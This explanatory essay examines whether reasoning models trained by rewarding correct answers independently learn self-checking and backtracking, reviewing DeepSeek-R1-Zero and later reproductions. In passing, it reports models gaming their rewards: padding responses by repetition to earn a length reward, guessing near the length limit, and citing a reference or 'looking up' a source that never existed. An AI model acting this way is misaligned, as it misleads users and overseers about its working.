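# Why separately trained reasoning models come to behave alike

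## What did the first reasoning models appear to learn on their own?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before giving an answer. OpenAI released an early version of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone could download. Both companies relied heavily on rewarding correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and both reported that their models learned to correct their own mistakes and drop approaches that were failing. DeepSeek added that an experimental forerunner of R1 had picked up these habits, and a tendency to work longer on each problem, without anyone showing it how. Other laboratories soon reported similar results. One explanation is that solving hard problems requires these habits, so any model rewarded for solving them will develop them. Another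 is that the models were never very separate, since they were trained on much the same human writing with much the same methods.

### How a reward for answers can change the working

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underlying R1. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a mathematics question, it may produce a solution or more questions like those on an exam paper, since either is a plausible continuation. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on written examples of requests and good replies.

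A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. This text helps because each new token depends on the tokens before it, so later steps can use the intermediate results. Well before o1, researchers knew that a prompt as simple as "let's think step by step" could raise a model's scores.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes a model that can already do some of this and trains it on results. Lambert, who helped coin the term, summarises the method in the textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions and adjusting the weights towards the correct ones, often reusing the same questions. A short program marks the answers. For mathematics, it extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer; for code, it runs the model's program against test cases.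 A correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of the working. Researchers use the term zero-RL when developers apply RLVR directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning.

DeepSeek's algorithm for the adjustment step, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. Suppose the model answers one question eight times. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ; two are right and six are wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer $i$ then receives an "advantage",

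$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. That gives (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for each correct answer and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more probable and the tokens of the six wrong answers less probable. A limit on how much credit the algorithm gives for large changes in probability, together with a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, keeps the step modest.

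Because the scores are relative, a rare success counts for more than a routine one. If seven of the eight answers had been right, each would have scored only +0.38, and the wrong one −2.65. If all eight had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that the method works only if the starting model is already a decent guesser.

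A reward based only on the final answer can still change the working that leads to it. Suppose that, of the eight answers in the earlier example, both correct ones included a check of the result, but only one of the six wrong ones did. The advantages of the answers with a check add up to about +2.9, and those of the answers without one add up to about −2.9. If this pattern holds over thousands of questions, checking becomes more common, even though it is never rewarded directly. If instead one of the two correct answers and three of the six wrong ones contained a check, the advantages of the checked answers would add up to zero, and the question would make checking neither more nor less common. (These sums are rough, since they ignore the length of the answers and the limits on the update.) So a habit can spread in this way only if it already appears in some of the samples, and appears more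 often in the successful ones.

Training on outcomes alone credits every token of a successful answer, including the detours and dead ends. Kambhampati told Science News that it is therefore strange to train this way and conclude that the model has learned something about the process. He is right about any single answer. Over many answers, a useless detour should gain nothing on average unless it tends to accompany something useful, in which case it will become more common too. A turn of phrase that regularly accompanies careful working could spread this way.

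### Checking, backtracking and longer working

Self-verification means checking an intermediate or final result before relying on it. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 writes 408, divides it by 24, gets 17, and only then gives its answer.

Backtracking means abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point to try another. Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. A model starts with 8 × 4 = 32 but finds no way to reach 24 with the remaining 7 and 8. It goes back to the original four numbers and tries 8 ÷ 8 = 1, which leads to 7 − 1 = 6 and then 6 × 4 = 24.

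Responses get longer over the course of training, so seeing the trend requires comparing answers from different stages. Early on, a model asked how many primes lie below 30 might reply "10" and stop. Thousands of updates later, the same model might list the candidates, strike out 21 and 27 as multiples of 3, count what is left, count again, and then reply "10". The second response is many times longer and no more correct, although on a harder question the extra work might have determined whether the answer was right.

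Checking and backtracking often come with a reflection marker, a word such as "wait" that signals reconsideration. But a model can write "wait, let me double-check" and then copy its previous line unchanged. It can also check its work without a marker, as in the division of 408 by 24 above. Much of the early evidence consists of counts of these words.

### What OpenAI and DeepSeek reported

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, says that the model learned through reinforcement learning to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one fails. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls these behaviours error correction, factoring and backtracking, and treats them as facts that any theory of o1's training must fit.

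Three sentences in a product announcement are limited evidence for that claim. OpenAI measured accuracy. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy also rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer. To show the habits themselves, OpenAI provided a handful of sample chains of thought from o1-preview, the early release, but did not report how often o1 corrected itself or how that changed during training. Outsiders could not count these corrections themselves, because OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. The announcement also did not describe what training came before the reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from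 it whether o1 found these habits or had examples to copy.

DeepSeek disclosed far more. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that many later discussions conflate. R1-Zero, the forerunner mentioned above, was the first prominent case of zero-RL. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base using GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning. It gave equal weight to two rewards, one for accuracy and one for format, which required the model to enclose its working in a pair of tags. In a short prompt template, DeepSeek told the model to reason before answering, but did not mention checking or second attempts. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of roughly 5.3 million answers.

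R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This gain is better evidence than OpenAI's comparison because it follows one model through training, while OpenAI compared two different models. Taking the most common answer among many samples raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, most of the improvement came on the harder problems. Accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to about 90%, while the easier grades reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

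Response length also grew steadily, and the paper describes chains of thought that run from hundreds to thousands of tokens. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth solely to the model's own adaptation, which isn't quite consistent with the training settings they describe. They cut off responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that, and they report that raising the limit made both length and performance jump. The higher limit therefore explains some of the growth, but not all of it, because length was rising well before the change.

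To measure reflection, the team asked three experts for words that signal it and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to seven-fold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

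How much this shows depends on what was counted. "But" and "however" are common in any long argument. If the figure is a total per response, responses that grow several times longer would contain several times as many of these words with no change in style. The increase in "wait" is harder to attribute to length, because the word went from almost never appearing to appearing often. But its spikes fall close to the step at which DeepSeek doubled the length limit, and one run cannot separate a new stage of learning from the effects of extra room. Word counts also don't show how often R1-Zero tested a result or gave up on an approach.

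The best-known evidence is a passage in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero worked on the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. It squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and got a fourth-degree equation in $x$. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", said it would re-evaluate step by step, and went back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues present this as the moment the model learned to rethink, and call it an aha moment for themselves too. But in the printed excerpt, the model then squares both sides just as it did before, and the excerpt ends before it reaches an answer. The passage shows the model returning to an earlier point, but not finding an error or a better route, and one chosen example can't establish how common such returns were.

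*Nature* published the work in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team responded to reviewers by toning down its anthropomorphic descriptions and giving more detail about its training data. The training data matters because a base model that already reflected before any reward would change how we should interpret all these figures.

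### Why R1 and Kimi k1.5 are weaker evidence

R1, the model that the public used, was trained differently. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek collected thousands of the successful ones, had human annotators rewrite some in a natural conversational style, and prompted a language model to rewrite more the same way. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples before any reinforcement learning, and says it preferred examples whose reasoning included reflection and verification. Training continued with a round of reinforcement learning, a second fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

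R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often wrote "I", which DeepSeek had chosen because users find it engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid style of R1's reasoning patterns "primarily reflect[s] DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's habit of stopping to reconsider in a chatty first person is therefore poor evidence about what reinforcement learning finds unaided, because DeepSeek selected and polished it. R1's additional training made little difference on AIME, where it scored 79.8%, about two points above R1-Zero.

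Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared at the same time; Lambert dates both reports 22 January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a news summary covering both models, explains that the Kimi team also fine-tuned on long chains of thought before reinforcement learning, and credited that step with enabling the model to devise its own problem-solving strategies. The resulting long responses were more accurate but more expensive, so the team added a second round of reinforcement learning to shorten them, which cut the average response by around 20% on AIME 2024 and roughly 10% on a set of MATH problems. Kimi k1.5 is therefore a second case of long reasoning improving accuracy under reinforcement learning. People often cite it as an independent second discovery, but of the founding reports, only the one on R1-Zero documents a model starting to reason at length without examples.

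### The claim to be tested

The method and the story that came with it spread anyway. Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025, and Raschka (2025) writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that essentially every major developer released a reasoning model after R1 and that RLVR and GRPO dominated the year. That December, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy summed up the common view in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, writing that language models trained against automatic checks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". Karpathy points readers to the DeepSeek paper for examples.

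"Spontaneously" could mean only that nobody wrote the strategies into the reward, which is true of R1-Zero. The stronger reading is that separate training runs arrived at the same habits because checking, backtracking and reasoning at greater length are what solve the problems.

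## Which of these behaviours have other groups reproduced?

Reproductions began within days. On 25 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek's report, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology posted results from a small zero-RL project called SimpleRL. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical base model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about a hundredth as many as R1-Zero's base model. Training on 8,000 problems from MATH, without worked solutions, doubled accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 33.3%, or from 5 to 10 of the exam's 30 problems. Responses first became shorter, because training soon discouraged the base model's tendency to write program code alongside its working. They then grew longer. The group also reported self-reflection, based on sample outputs. They say that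 they ran many of the experiments before R1 came out and had independently settled on a similar method.

Their algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and scores each answer against that prediction instead of against the other answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open-source project, also used PPO, and dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had used for a smaller version of R1-Zero. Length and scores both rose, and the result beat DeepSeek's smaller version on AIME 2024 after a tenth of the training steps. Evidently the growth does not depend on GRPO's way of scoring or on the drift penalty. Curves of length and accuracy look the same whether a model is checking its work or padding it, so they don't show what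 the extra text consisted of.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, examined the wording of a model's responses during training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, whose AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 2.1% to 37.1% while its responses lengthened from about 500 tokens. They tracked words associated with verification ("double check"), reflection ("wait") and correction ("revise"). These words became more common during training, but the ratio was already about 0.1 before training began. The word lists can also miscount, because "correct" counts as a sign of correction although a model may be writing "the correct answer is 7". In experiments on smaller models, the team also tried a prompt that told the model to verify its steps and use phrases such as "wait" and "double check", and they recommend such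 detailed prompts. A run that used one could not show that a model picks up these phrases unprompted.

### One recipe, ten base models

All three projects had used Qwen2.5 models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to learn whether that mattered. They applied GRPO to ten base models: six from Qwen2.5, two from the French company Mistral, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems and was rewarded only for correct final answers. The team then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label responses to olympiad problems for four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (splitting a problem into smaller steps) and enumeration (working through all the cases).

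Accuracy rose in all ten models, but their behaviours changed differently. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to roughly 50% of responses. Verification and enumeration grew three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The two smallest Qwen models mostly learned to set subgoals, with smaller gains in verification. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B often showed these behaviours from the start, and the frequency barely changed even as their responses lengthened and their scores improved. A longer response from a trained Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught it to check its work, and most early reproductions relied on similar models.

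In a sample produced after training, Mistral-Small-24B uses the new behaviour to correct an error. It substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that the solution fails a condition, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. DeepSeek's published "aha moment" contains no such correction.

Mistral-7B is the clearest failure. Its responses grew longer, but many hit the length limit, and the researchers found incoherent text in a mixture of languages when they read them. Verification and backtracking stayed rare. Its average score across six benchmarks still rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, mostly because its score on grade-school word problems rose from 21% to 75%. At that level, a model can evidently improve a lot without learning to check its work, perhaps by learning to finish its working and state an answer.

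The study also casts doubt on the group's own first result, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer counts as a clean case of growing length. When the group returned to this model, the length of responses that finished within its 4,000-token limit hardly changed under either PPO or GRPO. The average over all responses did change, but mainly because the share that hit the limit changed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the limit left too little room and that the MATH problems were too easy for the model, and either could be right.

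Success also required tuning. Researchers trained weak models on easy problems and strong models on hard ones. On the hard problems, Mistral-7B rarely found a correct answer and its training broke down. Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed when they added a penalty for badly formatted answers, because the penalty also applied to correct working in the wrong format. The ten runs therefore show what the method can produce after researchers have fitted it to the model.

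### When word counts and model judges disagree

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label behaviours because they distrusted keyword counts, and they compared the two methods on the same training run. Words such as "wait", "recheck", "alternatively" and "however" stayed rare in DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses throughout, but the behaviours GPT-4o labelled became much more common. The researchers read responses where the methods disagreed and found many behaviours without any keyword. In one response, the model recalculated a dot product and two magnitudes before working out the cosine of an angle.

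Keyword counts miss unannounced checks of that kind, but a model acting as judge can overcount them. GPT-4o was instructed to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which could make its labelling too generous. It is also debatable whether recalculating a quantity just before using it counts as verification.

Length causes a further difficulty, because the team reported the share of responses that contained a behaviour at least once. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200. Suppose the judge finds verification in 5% of 300-token stretches, before and after training alike. A 300-token response then has a 5% chance of the label, and a 1,200-token response has a chance of

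$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%.$$

That is a 3.7-fold rise with no change in how often the model checks per line of working, and it is about as large as the rise Zeng and colleagues report. A model that checks at the same rate over four times as much working does check more, so the increase can be real, but it may reflect little more than longer responses. Length doesn't explain the rise from 1% to 50% in Mistral-Small-24B, because at a constant rate the responses would have to be about 69 times as long.

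### Instruction-tuned models, images and open data

Most of the reported failures began with models that had already had supervised fine-tuning to follow instructions. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained three such models with PPO. They developed their project, RLSP, at the same time as DeepSeek's. When they rewarded only correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to search for solutions in mathematics, as judged mainly by response length, but not in programming. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not learn to search even in mathematics.

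The team then changed the reward to weight correctness at 80% and length at 20%. Backtracking and verification then appeared in sample outputs from both model families. One problem was to find the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. The Llama model trained on correctness alone answered 2/9. With the length reward, it listed the ten possible endings from 00 to 90, found that five are divisible by 4, tried two other approaches and correctly answered 1/2. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length can be expected to produce longer responses, so the more notable result is the backtracking and verification in them. In some runs, though, the models earned the length reward by repeating themselves.

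The failure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may not conflict with the gains that Zeng and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, because theirs was the base model and the two groups measured different things. Ye and colleagues point out that their drift penalty adds up token by token, so it discourages long responses unless something offsets it. Earlier fine-tuning may also matter. When Zeng and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions, later reinforcement learning produced less verification, backtracking and enumeration, and more fine-tuning reduced these behaviours further.

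The contrast between base and instruction-tuned models recurs with images. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2-VL-2B, a base model that takes images as well as text, using questions about the positions of objects. Its responses became shorter at first, then longer, and its accuracy on a test of spatial reasoning rose from 31% to 59%. Part of that gain must have come from learning to answer at all, since the base model scored 0.16% on questions about depth, where a guess between two objects would often be right. The only evidence that the model reconsiders its answers is one excerpt, which ends after the model concludes that a bed is not above a doorway and writes "But wait! I can think of something else".

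The instruction-tuned version of the same model did not learn to reconsider its answers. When asked whether a box or a desk was nearer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each, which it could not do, and answered "box". It still scored 66% on the same test, higher than the version that reconsidered. Rewarding length made its responses longer but no more accurate. Zhou and colleagues compare three other reproductions with images, all from instruction-tuned models: two showed no reconsideration and one did. Instruction tuning makes the behaviour less likely but does not rule it out. The higher score also suggests that long written reasoning may not help much with questions about what is visible in a picture.

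Alibaba has not released the training data for its Qwen models, so the Qwen results cannot show what the models had seen beforehand. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran zero-RL on a 7-billion-parameter Allen Institute for AI model with publicly available training data. They removed test questions from the training material and trained the model on 13,300 mathematics problems. AIME scores rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly afterwards. As a control, the team repeated the training with random rewards, and scores stayed flat or fell. Random rewards might have raised scores if the model had memorised the test answers, so the improvement in the main experiment probably reflects better problem-solving.

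The team also ran the same training on two early versions of the base model. One was pretrained on too little written reasoning in the late stages, and its responses stayed the same length during the run. Ettinger and colleagues say that it did not backtrack or verify its answers, though they cite the unchanged length as their evidence. Both runs used the same reward, so the difference came from the base model's pretraining data.

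### Ring-Zero at a trillion parameters

The largest reproduction so far is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026), from Renmin University of China and Ant Group. The team trained two base models of the same design, one with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion. They modified GRPO so that rare tokens in successful answers would gain probability faster. Each answer could earn one point for being correct and one for using the required format. In the first stage of training, the larger model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. The smaller model reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps. In later stages, the team fine-tuned the original base model on condensed versions of the trained model's solutions and resumed reinforcement learning, which raised the larger model's score to about 94%.

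Tang and colleagues describe five behaviours that they say emerged without demonstration: self-verification, parallel reasoning, structured steps, human-like asides and what they call context anxiety. They illustrate each with selected examples but do not report how often it occurs, so the quality of the examples matters.

The example of self-verification is sound. The model finds the volume of liquid in a horizontal cylindrical tank, checks the answer against a standard formula and then by integration, and all three results agree. It introduces the formula with "Looking up similar problems", but the training set-up as described includes no search tool, so this account of where the formula came from is false.

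Parallel reasoning means trying several approaches in one response and comparing the results. In the example, a bride at a church door receives ten red and ten white roses in random order. She steps forward for each red rose and back for each white one, and the model has to find the probability that she enters. It answers 10/11, the probability that she is at some point ahead of where she started. But it began by assuming that she must get ten steps ahead, which happens only if the first ten roses are all red, a chance of 1 in 184,756. The model never reconciles this assumption with its answer in the excerpt, so the example does not show independent methods reaching the same result.

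The structured steps are headings such as "Step 1", and the prompt did ask the model to reason step by step. The asides include "brain fart" after a suspected mistake and "wing it" before a guess. Tang and colleagues suspect that the asides come from internet forums in the pretraining text, and it is hard to see how they could help solve a problem.

Context anxiety is their name for abandoning a hard problem near the length limit and guessing. The reward encourages this because a response that hits the limit earns nothing, while a wrong guess in the right format still earns the format point. Asked to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn in, the model cites "the time I've invested", guesses 20, and supports the guess with a reference it claims to have found. The answer is 110, because every triangle needs the diagonal, one of 11 horizontal lines and one of 11 vertical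 lines, and 11 of those 121 pairs cross on the diagonal itself, so they form no triangle.

Tang and colleagues had to add a hand-designed reward to get structured steps and self-verification from the 104-billion-parameter model, and they conclude that larger models do not need this help. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Zeng and colleagues saw verification increase in models with 7, 8 and 24 billion parameters without rewarding it. The 104-billion-parameter model was also capable of better reasoning than it found by trial and error. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned its base version on the larger model's solutions, it scored 86.2% on AIME 2024, about 15 points more than it had reached through its own reinforcement learning.

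### Discovery, then sharpening

Tang and colleagues also asked whether training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They compared pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts does. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They take this as evidence of a "discovery" phase, in which the model becomes able to solve new problems, followed by a "sharpening" phase, in which it solves the same problems more consistently.

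The arithmetic makes the boundary less clear. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, pass@1 is 0.1% and pass@1024 is already 64%. If it solves the problem half the time, pass@1 is 50% and pass@1024 is practically 100%. Making a very rare success common therefore raises both figures, even though the model could solve the problem all along. An early rise in pass@1024 shows that some problems went from almost never solved to sometimes solved, but not that the reasoning was new. Tang and colleagues describe the first phase as unlocking abilities that lay dormant after pretraining, and they regard what the model learned in pretraining as a firm upper limit.

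Smaller runs support at least the early part of this picture. Zeng and colleagues found that training raised Mistral-Small-24B's pass@k by 13 to 30 points for $k$ up to 128, and Ettinger and colleagues saw a decent improvement in pass@32.

### Which behaviours recur

| Run | Starting model | Algorithm | Behaviour reported | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PPO | Longer responses, self-reflection | Length, sample outputs |
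| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | PPO, no drift penalty | Longer responses | Length |
| STILL-3-Zero, Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | RLVR, no drift penalty | Longer responses, more reflection markers | Length, keyword counts |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues | Ten base models | GRPO | More verification in Mistral-24B, Llama and DeepSeek-Math; little change in Qwen 7B and 32B; none in Mistral-7B | GPT-4o labels |
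| RLSP, Ye and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 | PPO | Backtracking and verification, usually only with a length reward | Length, sample outputs |
| VisualThinker, Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | GRPO | Longer responses, reconsideration; trivial reasoning in the instruction-tuned version | Length, sample outputs |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | OlmoRL, the team's own RLVR system | Better scores; no growth or checking from a base model with too little reasoning data | Scores, length |
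| Ring-Zero, Tang and colleagues | Ling-2.5, 104B and 1T | Modified GRPO | Five behaviours at 1T; added reward needed at 104B | Selected examples |

Higher accuracy is the most consistent result, appearing even in the runs with trivial or incoherent reasoning. Longer responses are nearly as common but the least informative result, because they accompanied real checking in Mistral-Small-24B, little new behaviour in the larger Qwen models and gibberish in Mistral-7B.

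Self-verification has the broadest support of these behaviours. It increased in base models from Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek, it appears in Ring-Zero's examples, and the larger Qwen models had it before training. Backtracking appears in samples from several model families, but only Mistral-Small-24B showed a large measured increase. Ring-Zero also tried several approaches to one problem, as did RLSP's Llama model, which was trained with a reward that favoured length. Only Tang and colleagues report the asides and the context anxiety.

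The case for verification as a general result depends heavily on one study, SimpleRL-Zoo. It is the only one of the eight projects that measured how often responses contained a behaviour rather than a word, and it used one judge and one prompt.

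## How independent were the training runs, and what could explain their similarity?

When models from different training runs all check their work, this supports the idea that hard problems teach checking only if the runs shared little else that could have produced the habit. Two runs are not independent tests of the idea if, supposing it were false, seeing the habit in one would still lead us to expect it in the other. Runs from the same base model are not independent, because whatever put the habit into that model affects both.

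Having separate teams does not by itself make the training runs independent. Zeng and colleagues arrived at much the same method as DeepSeek on their own, which is good evidence that the method is easy to find. It is weaker evidence about checking, because many other teams used the same family of base models and the same problems. Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* describes several projects as independent reproductions of R1-Zero's training, completed within days of its release on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Given that speed, most of them probably applied DeepSeek's published recipe to a downloadable model.

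### Starting models

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) lists 15 competitive open reproductions that used RLVR. Ten start from Qwen2.5 models, five of them from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Three more start from smaller versions of R1, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen models on R1's output, so they had been trained on examples of R1 checking its work before their own reinforcement learning began. Light-R1 starts from a checkpoint that its team had already fine-tuned on data from R1. Only Xiaomi's MiMo-7B starts from a base model that its developers built themselves.

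Zeng and colleagues warn that Qwen2.5 may not represent base models in general. They attribute its early habits of reflection to the large amount of model-written data in its pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a study of test questions leaking into training data, notes that several training methods that raise Qwen2.5's scores, including random rewards, fail on Llama or OLMo.

Published training runs probably agree more than attempted ones did, because few teams publish their failures and a list of competitive reproductions leaves them out. *DeepSeek-R1* is an exception. It reports that the company's early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters consistently failed. Responses grew longer but became repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The method started to work when the team moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

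### What the base models had read

Base models from different companies also share much of their training data, because developers collect many of the same public web pages. Some of those pages now contain text written by other companies' models. In the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek says that it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it had noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and it acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

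DeepSeek also reports in the supplement that the mathematics and code in the pretraining data exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning traces, or recorded chains of thought. It says this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could then select. Yet elsewhere in the supplement it describes R1-Zero as exploring reasoning patterns "independent of human priors". Since the model had already learned from human writing, that description can be true only if it means that nobody fine-tuned R1-Zero on human solutions.

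According to Scientific American, press reports in January 2025 said OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. When the *Nature* referees asked about this, DeepSeek said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, but acknowledged that its base model would have absorbed whatever AI-generated text was already online. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said the rebuttal was as convincing as any that a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the training method probably did not need OpenAI's examples.

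The replications support Tunstall on that point, since many succeeded without examples from OpenAI during reinforcement learning. But they can't show where the base models got their habits, because most began from Qwen models whose pretraining data Alibaba has not released. DeepSeek has not released its data either, and *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a published critique of the *Nature* paper, lists this among its main objections.

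DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of DeepSeek-V3-Base, two months before OpenAI released o1, and OpenAI never showed users o1's raw chains of thought. Any OpenAI text in the training data therefore came almost entirely from earlier models such as GPT-4, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that such models rarely reflect or backtrack. Their text could have taught the base model to write tidy step-by-step solutions, but the habit of stopping and starting again more likely came from human writing.

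DeepSeek also tested this by applying zero-RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1, so the base model could not have seen a reasoning model's output. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The 2025 result is more persuasive because that exam took place after the base model's release, so the model could not have memorised the answers in pretraining. DeepSeek concludes that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself. But it reports only accuracy for this run, and higher accuracy doesn't establish that the model learned such strategies. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-7B's scores rose with hardly any checking or backtracking. Qwen2-Math-7B could also have learned from human-written reasoning, which was already plentiful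 online.

For later models, copying is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues describe eight public collections of 817 to 1.4 million fine-tuning examples each, whose long chains of thought come wholly or partly from R1. A model fine-tuned on one of these collections learns R1's habits directly. A base model can also pick them up from any web crawl made after January 2025, unless its developers filter them out. Some developers also deliberately add worked reasoning during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. Ring-Zero is far larger than most reproductions, but it is weaker evidence against copying than R1-Zero, because its base model dates from after R1's output had spread widely on the web.

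### Algorithms, problems and prompts

In the same news story, which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature* in September 2025, Sun said that R1 might have inspired, in one way or another, almost all of that year's work so far on reinforcement learning in language models. The list of 15 reproductions fits that description. All of them reward correct answers, and eight also reward a required format. Five use GRPO, three use PPO, and the rest use close relatives of the two. As Zhang and colleagues explain, these algorithms all try to increase the same quantity, the expected reward

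$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\left[r(o)\right],$$

where $q$ is a question, $o$ is a response sampled from the model $\pi$, and $r(o)$ is the reward for that response. The algorithms differ in how they reduce the noise in their estimates, limit the size of each update and discourage drift from a reference model. When PPO and GRPO give similar results, we learn that these details matter little. We do not learn what would happen without the common core, which is to sample whole responses and reinforce the successful ones.

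The problem sets overlap as well. Many mathematics collections draw on NuminaMath, a large compilation of competition problems. *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, for example, took most of its 129,000 problems from sources that include a cleaned set of 72,000 derived from NuminaMath, and added others from MATH and past AIME exams. At least four of the coding sets in the survey include problems from TACO. Models also help select the problems. *Big-Math* dropped those that two Llama models had failed to solve in repeated attempts, and *KodCode* used R1 to write solutions and tests.

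Shared problems complicate the comparison differently from shared base models, because the problems are the proposed cause of the similarity. If every run trains on competition questions and checking improves the results, the runs may be good evidence that checking helps on those questions without showing much about hard problems in general. The usual filters narrow the range of problems further. Several teams remove proofs and multiple-choice questions because a program can't mark them reliably, and DeepSeek also left proofs out of its mathematics data. The remaining questions mostly have a single short answer, which a model can often test by substituting it back into the problem.

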